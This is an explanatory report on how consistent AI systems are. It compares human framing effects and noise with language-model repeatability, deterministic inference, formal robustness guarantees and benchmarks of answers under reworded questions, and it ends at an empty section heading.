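# Consistency in learned AI systems and the guarantees available for it

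## What consistency means and what counts as a guarantee

A person or machine that makes judgements is consistent if it gives the same answer, or logically compatible answers, to inputs that should count as alike. A doctor who reads the same X-ray differently on Monday and on Thursday is inconsistent, and so is a bank that refuses one applicant a loan and grants it to another with the same finances. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn from examples now make or inform many such judgements. This report covers how far these systems treat like cases alike, and what anyone can guarantee about their answers to inputs that nobody has tried yet. Much of the vocabulary comes from research on human judgement, which also provides a standard of comparison.

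### The human yardstick

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known demonstration of human inconsistency. Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia answered short questionnaires, one of which described a disease outbreak that would otherwise kill 600 people. A group of 152 chose between Program A, which would save 200 people, and Program B, which had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A. Another 155 people read the same story and chose between the same two programmes, relabelled C and D and described in terms of deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die, and under Program D there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose C, although it is the same programme as A.

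A framing effect is a change of choice caused only by describing the same facts in different words. Each respondent saw only one wording, so the experiment doesn't show any individual contradicting themselves. But the share preferring the certain option fell by 50 points between the two wordings, so if the two groups were alike, at least half of the people in them would have chosen differently under the other wording. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. They explained that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life saved or lost counts for a little less. Saving 200 people then feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which favours the certain option, while losing 400 feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, which favours the gamble.

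Framing pushes people in a predictable direction, but much of the variation in human judgement has no direction at all. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) defines noise as unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. The three measure it with a noise audit, in which an organisation gives identical cases to many of its professionals, who work independently, and compares the answers. At an insurance company, the median difference between two underwriters pricing the same case was 55%, according to passages from the book quoted in Arnold Kling's review for Econlib. When Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked 828 chief executives and senior managers how much variation they would expect between experts, the median answer was 10%. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem Noise* gives the result in dollars, with an example in which one underwriter quotes $9,500 and another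 $16,700, a gap equal to 55% of their average. The two errors do not cancel out, because the low quote probably loses money on the policy and the high one may send the customer to a competitor.

People also disagree with themselves. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from the book by Kahneman and his co-authors, reports that when software developers estimated the completion time of the same task on two separate days, their estimates differed by 71% on average.

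The cost of noise follows from a formula that Kahneman, in remarks published by Thought Economics, called "very simple and quite compelling":

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

Bias here is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors around that average. Suppose the right premium for a case is $12,000, and four underwriters quote $10,000, $12,000, $14,000 and $16,000. Their errors, in thousands of dollars, are −2, 0, 2 and 4. The average error is 1, so bias squared is 1. The errors lie 3, 1, 1 and 3 away from that average, so noise squared is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. The mean squared error is (4 + 0 + 4 + 16)/4 = 6, which is the sum of bias squared and noise squared. If all four underwriters quoted $13,000, there would be no noise and the mean squared error would fall to 1. A machine that quoted $15,000 every time would also have no noise,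 but its mean squared error would be 9, higher than the underwriters' original 6.

Researchers can measure noise, the scatter in a set of judgements, without knowing the right answer, much as a person looking at the back of a shooting target can see how widely the shots spread but cannot see the bull's-eye. Most measurements of consistency in AI systems also work without the right answers, so they cannot show whether a system's outputs are correct.

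### The claim that algorithms are free of noise

Kahneman and his co-authors saw automation as the most complete cure for noise. Sunstein's *Governing by Algorithm* (2022) states flatly that algorithms eliminate it. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony said a machine would keep making the same judgements "so long as the algorithm doesn't change". On a University of Chicago podcast, Sunstein explicitly extended the claim to machine learning. Sunstein and Sibony both added that an algorithm may still be biased.

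Their favourite evidence is a bail program by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that predicts which defendants will flee or commit crimes before trial. In his lecture text *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, Sunstein writes that the program could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people than human judges do, and calls it "not at all noisy". The figure is good evidence that the program is accurate, but it does not isolate the effect of noise, because Sunstein attributes much of the judges' error to their bias toward giving too much weight to the current charge.

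The claim is nearly a truism for a fixed formula, since a rule that adds up points returns the same total for the same entries every time. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a notice of the book in the Michigan Law Review, objects that a learned system is different because a training program derives its rules from examples. If the examples are past human judgements, the system may learn their noise too. Training also involves chance, so two runs on the same data can produce systems that behave differently. The notice concedes that a trained model can ignore a judge's mood or the weather, and that one might still call it noiseless because it repeats its quirks consistently. On that reading, though, the noise in the human judgements has become bias in the model.

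How far the claim holds depends on the type of noise. Advisor Perspectives' *Understanding Our Dismal Ability to Forecast* (2021) writes the book's noise term as a sum of three squares. Level noise is the difference between generally harsh and generally lenient judges, stable pattern noise comes from each judge's lasting reactions to particular kinds of case, and occasion noise comes from the difference between a judge's good and bad days. Replacing fifty underwriters with one model removes level noise and stable pattern noise because only one judge is left, although that judge's peculiarities now affect every customer. Occasion noise disappears only if the model always gives the same output for the same input, which deployed language models do not always do. Even when several models judge the same matter, they may vary less than people. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a law paper, reports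 much more disagreement among humans than among models, across different model families, settings and prompts.

It is harder to decide what counts as the same case. The bail program takes recorded facts such as the current offence and prior criminal history, so a defendant has more or less one description. If a program takes ordinary prose instead, the same defendant can be described in many ways. Even if the program always gives the same answer to a given wording, its answer may change when the wording does.

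Most such programs are neural networks. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its simple units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the previous layer, combines them according to the weights, and outputs a new number. In a classifier, each neuron in the last layer represents a possible label, and the label with the highest value is the answer. Training consists of repeatedly showing the network examples and adjusting the weights slightly so that its outputs come closer to the desired ones. After training, the weights no longer change, so the network is a fixed formula, though no person wrote it and few can read it.

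A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Given a question, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. A surrounding program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again until the answer is complete. If the program always picks the most probable option, the procedure has no deliberate randomness. Many services instead pick at random according to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature that controls how often less probable options are chosen.

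### Four demands that go by one name

Writers on language models use "consistency" to mean several things. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition; some of the definitions in use contradict each other. It helps to separate four demands.

Repeatability, the narrowest demand, requires the same output each time for exactly the same input. The software developers did not meet it. Repeatability is also the easiest demand to check, because nobody has to decide which inputs are alike.

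Consistency under rewording is a stricter requirement, which Novikova and colleagues write as f(X) = f(Y) whenever X and Y mean the same. Respondents to the disease problem did not meet it, and researchers have since given language models similar matched questions. Any such test depends on someone's judgement that two texts mean the same, and a careless paraphrase can make a consistent system look inconsistent.

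Logical agreement concerns answers to different questions. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes it as the requirement that a model not contradict itself, its knowledge base or the rules of logic. A model that accepts a statement should reject its negation, and one that accepts "X implies Y" and "Y implies Z" should accept "X implies Z". In a human example from Tversky and Kahneman, 150 people made two choices together: a sure gain of $240 or a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of these people, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the risky gain and the sure loss, which together are better in every event, with a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When another group of 86 people saw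 these combined odds, all of them chose the better pair.

Behaving consistently across situations is the broadest requirement and the hardest to define. A system must apply the same norms when the setting changes, so a model that refuses to deceive a customer in a conversation should also refuse when it is negotiating by email. Novikova and colleagues include research on moral consistency here, along with work on models that apply different norms to similar situations. Someone must first decide which differences between situations should matter. The Michigan notice gives the example of criminal sentences, which should vary with the crime and not with the defendant's race, but a range of choices between those easy cases depends on values.

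A system that meets one consistency requirement may still fail the others. For example, a language model that always picks the most probable next token can give the same answer every time it is given the same prompt, yet reverse that answer when a user rephrases the question.

Success on any of them doesn't make an answer true either. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked nine language models of different sizes trivia and science questions. For every wrong answer, they sampled 15 more from the same model and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer in larger models, while the number of self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. A popular way to catch mistakes is to ask a model the same question several times and distrust it if the answers differ, but this doesn't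 work on self-consistent errors. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, one such detector scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the varying errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. Asking a different model works better. A larger model from another family made the same self-consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions that one 14-billion-parameter model got consistently wrong.

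### The parts of a guarantee

These results describe how particular systems behaved on particular questions. A guarantee has to cover more than the questions tested, and training alone does not provide one. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) states that machine learning "offers no formal guarantees on the correctness of the resulting behaviour". A guarantee has three parts: the inputs it covers, the property guaranteed for them, and the strength of the guarantee.

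The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) combines the set and the property in one statement: for any input of a certain kind, the network produces an output of a certain kind. A specification states precisely which outputs are allowed for which inputs. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) writes it as a pair (Φ, Ψ), where Φ is a condition on inputs and Ψ is a condition on outputs. A network N satisfies the specification if Ψ(N(x)) holds for every input x that satisfies Φ.

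Consistency guarantees come in three strengths. Suppose an insurer promises that its pricing network never changes a quote when only the applicant's name changes. If the insurer tests 3,000 pairs of applications and finds no violations, it has strictly shown only that the promise holds for those pairs. If it drew the pairs at random from the same population as its future applications, the test also provides a statistical guarantee, because a true violation rate of 0.1% or higher would produce no violations in 3,000 pairs at most about 5% of the time. That guarantee no longer holds if next year's applicants differ from this year's, a change that researchers call distribution shift. The strongest guarantee is a proof, which uses the network's weights rather than a sample to show that no name within a stated set can change the quote.

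The property that researchers have tried hardest to prove is local robustness: no input within a stated distance of a given input changes the output class. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) defines it for a classifier f and an input x as

$$\forall x_0 \in \mathbb{R}^n:\quad \|x_0 - x\|_p \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \operatorname{argmax} f(x_0) = \operatorname{argmax} f(x)$$

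Here argmax picks out the label with the highest value, ε is the permitted distance, and the subscript p specifies how to measure that distance. The usual choice, p = ∞, measures it as the largest change in any single coordinate. For a photograph with brightness values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, the guarantee covers every image produced by lightening or darkening each pixel by up to 0.01.

A proof of local robustness guarantees only consistency. If the network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the proof shows that it will make the same mistake on every nearly identical picture. The proof also covers only the neighbourhood of one input. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that designers would ideally like to know about the neighbourhood of every input, but that tools for this global question cannot handle networks as large as the local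 tools can. In practice, designers prove or refute robustness around each input in a sample and use the results to estimate robustness elsewhere, so the claim about the whole network is tested but not proven. A useful classifier also cannot be robust everywhere. A chain of tiny steps connects any two images, so a network whose label never changed within distance ε of any image would have to give all images the same label.

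Local robustness can be proved for image models because the distance between images can be calculated. But proving that a language model answers a question the same way however it is phrased would require a condition Φ that picks out exactly the texts with the same meaning, and there is no agreed formula for that. Researchers instead use lists of paraphrases, written by people or generated by software. Consistent answers across such a list are test evidence, not proof that the model is consistent for every rewording.

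## Measurements of repeated runs on the same input

To test repeatability, researchers submit one prompt many times and count the different answers. Language models usually give more than one, partly because the program that runs the model is normally set to pick words at random. Even with that randomness switched off, small rounding differences in the arithmetic can change a word, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

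### Sampling and temperature

The probabilities for the next token, a word or fragment of a word, come from scores that the model computes for every token in its vocabulary. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the standard formula for the probability of token i, where z is a token's score and T is the temperature:

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

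Suppose only two tokens have a realistic chance of being chosen, with scores of 2 and 1. The first token has a probability of 88% at temperature 0.5, 73% at temperature 1, and 62% at temperature 2, the maximum listed in OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*. The formula would divide by zero at a temperature of 0, so serving programs instead take the highest-scoring token every time.

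Runs can be repeatable even at a higher temperature. The serving program computes its random numbers from a starting number called a seed, so the same seed always produces the same draws. But a seed controls only the sampling, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out. If the probabilities shift between runs, the same draw can select a different token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured such shifts on several kinds of chip and found them negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

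### Why answers vary at temperature 0

At temperature 0 there are no random draws, so every run should produce the same text. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). It gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

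The explanation starts with rounding, because computers store most numbers to a limited number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a machine that keeps three digits. Adding 1230 and 23.4 gives 1253.4, which the machine stores as 1250, so subtracting 1230 then leaves 20. Subtracting 1230 from 1230 first and then adding 23.4 gives 23.4. Real computers keep more digits, but they still compute (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 and 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. When the researchers added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, they got 102 different totals.

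A neural network's scores come from very long sums, so they depend slightly on the order of addition. Most language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many cores that work in parallel. In the operations that produce a model's answer, the order in which the cores finish almost never affects the result. When Thinking Machines researchers ran the same multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times, they got exactly the same result every time. Many engineers had thought that GPUs add numbers in whatever order the cores finish. Willison (2025) says he believed this too in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post named after the researchers' analysis.

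The order depends instead on how many requests the server is processing. To save time, a server groups requests from different users into a batch and runs them through the network together. With a large batch, each core can compute one request's sum in sequence. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the program splits each sum across several cores and then adds the partial results, which changes the order of addition.

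Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which depends on other users' requests. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would give identical outputs. But each user controls only their own request, so the variation looks random to them. Changing the hardware doesn't help, because servers with other kinds of chip also process requests in batches.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

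Most rounding differences don't change which token is chosen, because the highest-scoring token usually leads by a wide margin. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared 32,640 next-token choices by a small model when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The choice changed in 62 cases (0.19%). In all 62, the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other, which was true of only 4.3% of all the choices. Running the texts alone a second time changed no choices, which supports the view that batching caused the changes. In a separate comparison of number formats, the coarser of two 16-bit formats produced 320 changes and the finer one 45, while a 32-bit format produced none but used roughly twice the memory and computation.

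Even a rate of 0.19% per token can affect many answers, because an answer has many tokens and the model builds each new one on the text so far. If each token had an independent 0.2% chance of changing, a 300-token answer would have a 45% chance of containing at least one change. Many of these changes affect only the phrasing. To measure how often the result itself changes, Xin, Feng and colleagues (*Detent*, 2026) ran the 1,319 school mathematics problems of the GSM8K test under different server loads. Load alone changed the result on 33 of them, or 2.5%.

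Tests that use only one text length can also easily miss the problem. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no batch effect on texts of 512 tokens at any of three batch sizes. With the same model and texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the top two scores at about 54% of steps.

### Fixing the order of addition

The remedy is batch invariance, which means that every operation adds a request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In one step of the computation, a standard program might split a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 to keep the cores busy, and split it differently at another load. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the piece size instead, so that the same sum always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With this and similar changes, all 1,000 completions of the Feynman prompt were identical.

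The fix slows generation because the program can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. On a smaller model, the time to generate 1,000 short texts rose from 26 to 55 seconds, and a better version of one component brought it down to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the developers of SGLang, a widely used open-source serving program, adopted the method within two weeks. In their tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode produced as many as 18 different outputs, while the new mode always produced one. The average slowdown was 34%, and they recommended the new mode mainly for debugging and reproducible research.

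By November 2026, a system called Detent had removed most of the slowdown caused by making runs repeatable. Its developers, Xin and colleagues, noticed that many fast methods already add numbers in a fixed order, and that results vary because serving programs switch between methods as the load changes. Detent chooses the methods before the service starts and keeps to them. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the normal modes of SGLang and vLLM, another open-source serving program. The deterministic modes built into those two programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

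Much of the demand for repeatability comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and a training program adjusts its weights to favour the ones that score well. The training program recomputes the probability of each token, and rounding can make its results differ from those of the server that generated the answers. In one training run by Thinking Machines Lab, this mismatch eventually caused performance to collapse. A run in which the server and the training program used identical arithmetic stayed stable, although a standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse. Model developers therefore have their own reason to want repeatability, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using batch-invariant programs throughout that model's training and serving, with minimal loss of speed.

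Besides changes in batch size, results can vary when a server processes a long prompt in chunks or reuses stored results from an earlier prompt with the same beginning, because either can alter the order of addition. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, each in two versions, against these variations. Three of the four versions passed every test with the model Llama3.1-8B, but all four showed mismatches in every category of test with Gemma3-4B. The tests counted any difference in the stored scores as a mismatch, though most such differences would not change any word of the output.

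Qin and colleagues then built a serving program, Vosti, that passed all 5,488 of their comparisons across seven models. They also proved, with software that checks each step, that two requests with the same prompt and the same sampling state get identical scores and tokens however the server schedules its work. This is a guarantee in the full sense because it proves identical output for every prompt. The proof assumes, among other things, that the software translating the program into GPU instructions works correctly. Vosti generates text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but slower than the normal modes of either program.

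Every such guarantee holds for a fixed configuration. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) obtained identical results only after fixing the chip model, the software versions, the number format and how the network was divided among GPUs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* removes the last condition with a method of addition that gives the same result however many GPUs share the work. Image generators have the same batch problem, but *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports no known evaluation of an equivalent fix for them.

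### What users can get

Someone who runs an open model on their own machines can make its output repeatable by changing a setting. The two main serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, leave this setting off by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as a beta version and lists the models on which its developers have checked it, while SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* gives the default as "disabled". *LLM-42* (2026) presents a scheme that enforces repeatability only for the requests that need it, so the rest run at full speed.

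Customers of the large commercial services get much less. OpenAI's older guide, *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, told programmers how to get "mostly deterministic" outputs by setting a seed and checking a "system fingerprint", a code that identified the current combination of model weights and infrastructure. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that answers may vary even when the seed and fingerprint both match, and that longer answers vary more. OpenAI's current reference page marks both features as deprecated, meaning programmers should stop relying on them, and warns that "Determinism is not guaranteed".

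Anthropic returns an error if a programmer changes the temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8. Anthropic's *Create a Message* lists neither a temperature nor a seed among the request options. Customers therefore cannot request greedy, repeatable output from these models.

### Changes under the same name

Batch invariance cannot help if the provider changes the model or its instructions. A company may retrain the model, store its weights in a coarser number format to save money, move it to other chips, or edit the system prompt, which is the instructions the model receives before the user's text. The model's name can stay the same after any of these changes. Chauvin and colleagues report that users of X encountered altered system prompts in the chatbot Grok three times in 2025. Two of the incidents were publicly blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

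To find out how common such changes are, the researchers needed a test cheap enough to run every hour. Some services return each token with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. The researchers sent the single letter "x", asked for one token back, and recorded these log probabilities. Because batching makes the values fluctuate, they compared averages over successive 24-hour windows. In trials on models they had altered themselves, the method could detect a single step of further training. They estimated that hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two earlier methods.

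The researchers monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, for more than four months. Their method flagged 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, for which a customer might expect to know exactly what is running. The researchers asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

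No provider confirmed a specific change, so the 37 detections are only suspected changes. But each detection required the difference between windows to exceed its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations, so false alarms are unlikely and the count probably leaves out small changes. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and a shift in probabilities may not change any answer that a customer cares about. The method detected no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. At the average rate it would have detected about six, so OpenAI's service looks more stable than most, at least for the models that reveal their probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, revealed theirs. For the others, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops a test that uses only the answers.

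### Why repeatability says nothing about rewording

Anyone who controls the model, the hardware and the software can make a language model exactly repeatable, at temperature 0 or with a fixed seed. With Detent, this added 4% to 17% to the time per token. Exact repeatability removes occasion noise but has no bearing on framing effects, because it is guaranteed only for identical prompts. The two wordings of the disease problem are different prompts, so a perfectly repeatable system can still choose the certain option every time under one and the gamble every time under the other.

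The sizes of the two effects are also unrelated. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's main test, batching never changed the gap between the top two scores by more than 0.086, so it could reverse only near-ties. A new wording changes the numbers that enter the network at the first layer, and fixing the order of addition does not limit how far the scores then move. Repeatability does make the effect of wording easier to measure. One run of each version on a repeatable system is enough to show that the wording changed the answer, but on an ordinary service researchers must first run each version several times to learn how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same.

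## Tests with matched questions

A matched pair is two inputs that differ only in a feature that should not affect the answer. Researchers give a model each version in a fresh session and compare the answers. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the answer changes. Each person in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment saw only one wording, but a language model can answer both versions, each without the other in its context, so each flip is an inconsistency within one system.

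A flip rate means little without a baseline. Repeated runs of one wording show how often the answer changes when the question stays the same. Neutral paraphrases, which change the words without favoring any answer, show how often it changes under ordinary rewording. Suppose a model flips on 30% of pairs that swap a gain for a loss, 25% of neutral paraphrases, and 7% of repeated runs. The swap then adds only about 5 percentage points to the effect of ordinary rewording.

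### Advice under gain and loss wordings

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) introduces FrameBench-HPS, a benchmark that tests whether advice on serious decisions depends on how a user states a probability. In one item, a user is thinking of putting $8,000 of $20,000 in savings into a friend's startup. The gain version mentions a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version a 40% chance that it will not. GPT-5 drafted 288 scenarios, and the researchers selected and refined 240 of them, divided equally among healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. Each scenario appears with four probabilities of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and in three versions (gain, loss and neutral), which makes 2,880 prompts. Two people checked that the gain and loss versions of every scenario described the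 same decision.

Seven models answered every prompt at temperature 0, recommending "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rating the risk from 1 to 5. The recommendation differed between the gain and loss wordings in 2,153 of 6,644 complete sets (32.4%). Only 42 sets (0.63%) switched between yes and no, and all the other changes were to or from "uncertain". In 1,301 sets the recommendation went from uncertain under the gain wording to no under the loss wording, and in 681 it went from yes to uncertain. These two shifts make up 92% of the changes, so the loss wording mostly made the models more cautious. The models also rated the same action as riskier under the loss wording, by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20% and by 0.11 points when it was 80%.

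Reversals almost never happened, although the 32.4% is easy to misread as their rate. Still, a patient who hears "no" about a treatment may act differently from one who hears "uncertain".

The share of sets in which a model changed its recommendation ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Newer models from the same company were not always more consistent. GPT-5 changed its recommendation in 33.4% of sets, compared with 29.2% for the older GPT-4.1-mini.

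Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in conversational language and, to measure the effect of chance, ran every prompt three times on three of the models. Repeated runs of the same version disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons, while gain and loss versions disagreed in 34.3%. Run-to-run variation therefore accounts for at most about a fifth of the disagreement. The conversational prompts gave much the same flip rate as the original templates, so the effect doesn't depend on the templates' stiff phrasing. This comparison does not show how often a neutral rewording would change the advice.

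The researchers then repeated the test on the same 32 scenarios and three models, replacing the user's probability with a standard sentence that gives the chances of both success and failure. The share of changed recommendations fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. This replacement makes the gain and loss prompts identical, so only run-to-run variation is left, and 6.7% is close to the 7.1% from repeated runs. The models are still as sensitive to framing as before, but the prompts no longer differ in framing. Removing such differences from the input is also how standard forms can provide an exact guarantee. Instructing the models to work out both probabilities and ignore the phrasing was less effective, leaving a rate of 22.8%.

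### Pairs that are not quite equivalent

Gain and loss versions of a question are easy to check because the two percentages must add up to 100, but other pairs need closer reading. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models to vote for option A or option B in a life-or-death scenario, 20 times with each of two wordings. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with one wording and 68.8% with the other. The rate rose from 0% to 100% for Mistral's three models, but only from 25% to 35% for DeepSeek's three.

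The wordings are not strictly logically equivalent, though Wang and Zhang present them that way. In the first, a voter who chooses A is certain to survive, and a voter who chooses B dies if fewer than half of the voters choose B. In the second, B voters die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. The second wording omits what happens in an exact tie and what happens to A voters if A wins. A careful reader can infer that A voters survive, and an exact tie among all living humans hardly matters in practice. But A's safety is explicit only in the first wording, and the fact that a majority for B saves everyone is explicit only in the second, so some of the 64.5-point gap may be a sensible response to different information.

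The experiment also used only one matched pair of prompts. Its 3,280 trials rule out chance as the explanation for the gap, but they cannot show how much a neutral rewording of either prompt would have changed the votes.

In politics, word choice often implies a position. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked ten models about contentious policies and swapped terms such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The swap reversed the side that the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. The researchers acknowledge that such terms are not strictly equivalent, but the difference in meaning is part of the test, because they wanted to see whether models drift toward the politics that a user's vocabulary suggests.

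### Framing compared with ordinary paraphrase

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared framed cases with unframed paraphrases, a control that many framing experiments lack. Their benchmark contains 24,070 two-option cases, including moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. Three small open models, with 7 or 8 billion weights each, first answered the cases as written. The researchers then reframed each case to favour the option that the model had rejected. They retold the scenario in terms of a value that supports that option, described the option's consequences as immediate and those of the model's original choice as distant, or described the rejected option more vividly.

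The table gives the flip rate for each change, with the rate for neutral paraphrases in brackets.

| Change to the text | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retelling in terms of a value | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Immediate or distant consequences | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Vivid description | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

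Vivid description had no effect beyond that of paraphrase, so without the paraphrase control, Llama's 17.4% would have looked like a framing effect. Retelling the scenario produced rates 15 to 26 percentage points above the paraphrase rate, and changing the time of the consequences produced rates 7 to 18 points above it.

These differences probably overstate the effect of framing. Every reframing pushed against the model's original answer, while the paraphrases favored neither answer, so the reframings were more likely to cause a flip. Some reframings also altered the case. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a human moderator might reasonably treat the two differently. The change in timing had its largest effect in medical triage, where between 55% and 79% of answers flipped. Whether a treatment helps now or in several months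 is a medical fact that a good triage decision should take into account.

The paraphrase rates are perhaps more worrying. On average, these models changed about a tenth to a quarter of their decisions after rewordings that were meant to make no difference.

### Many wordings of one question

Most of these tests compare two versions of a question. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) asked about each case in dozens of ways and counted how often a model got every version right. Experts in law, finance and medicine settled the correct answers beforehand. In one case, a customer wants to know whom to name in a small-claims action against a chain store whose local branch has closed. The correct legal category is courts, and consumer law is a plausible wrong answer. The versions include "Is this a courts question?", "This is not a courts question, correct?" and the same questions about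 consumer law. Some versions add a premise that points toward one of the options.

Nine open models answered between 52% and 61% of the yes–no questions correctly, but none got every version of even one case right. On four-option multiple-choice questions, the models answered between 48% and 60% correctly and got every version right in between 1.4% and 35.2% of cases.

The zero makes the models look worse than they are. A model that answered "yes" to everything would get half the yes–no questions right but never complete a case, because the correct answer to half the versions of each case is "no". Most of the models did lean toward "yes". The standard is also strict, because each case has about 63 yes–no versions on average. A model with 99% accuracy and independent errors would get all 63 right only 53% of the time, and each additional wording would lower that figure.

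The multiple-choice results are better evidence of framing because the researchers could compare leading questions with a neutral one. Accuracy rose from 55–62% on the neutral question to 70–90% when the question named the correct option, and fell for seven of the nine models when it named a wrong one. Kim and colleagues made the models answer without working through the problem step by step, so the results may not carry over to models that reason before they answer.

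### Correcting an answer before giving it

A system can also look for framing effects while it is answering. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) developed a method for questions that involve social stereotypes, such as whether men are more rational than women or women more emotional than men. The model answers the question as the user wrote it, then rewrites the question in the opposite frame. From both versions, it writes a short guideline for treating them alike and revises its first answer to follow it. This takes four calls to the model instead of one.

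Lim and colleagues measured the difference between a model's bias score under positive wordings and its score under negative ones. On BBQ, a standard set of questions about stereotypes, DeFrame reduced this difference by 92% on average across eight models, and the overall bias by 93%. They used the BBQ questions that lack the information needed for an answer, so the correct reply is always "Unknown". A model that learned from its guideline to reply "Unknown" more often would improve on both measures without getting better at recognising equivalent questions. On a test with open-ended answers, the difference for Llama-3.1-8B fell by just under half.

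DeFrame also differs from the standard sentence in FrameBench-HPS, which makes the two prompts identical, because it depends on the model to restate the question well. Two users who start from opposite frames still send the model different text, and the revised answers are not guaranteed to agree.

Simpler instructions can make answers less consistent. When Hwang and colleagues told their three models to evaluate the options objectively, the overall flip rates rose from 22–32% to 51–53%. Random answers to two-option questions would flip 50% of the time, so the instruction seems to have made the new answers nearly random with respect to the original ones. The researchers reduced the rates to 13–21% by combining an instruction to rely on stable values with direct changes to the numbers inside the network, which require access to the weights.

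### Linked questions and the sure loss

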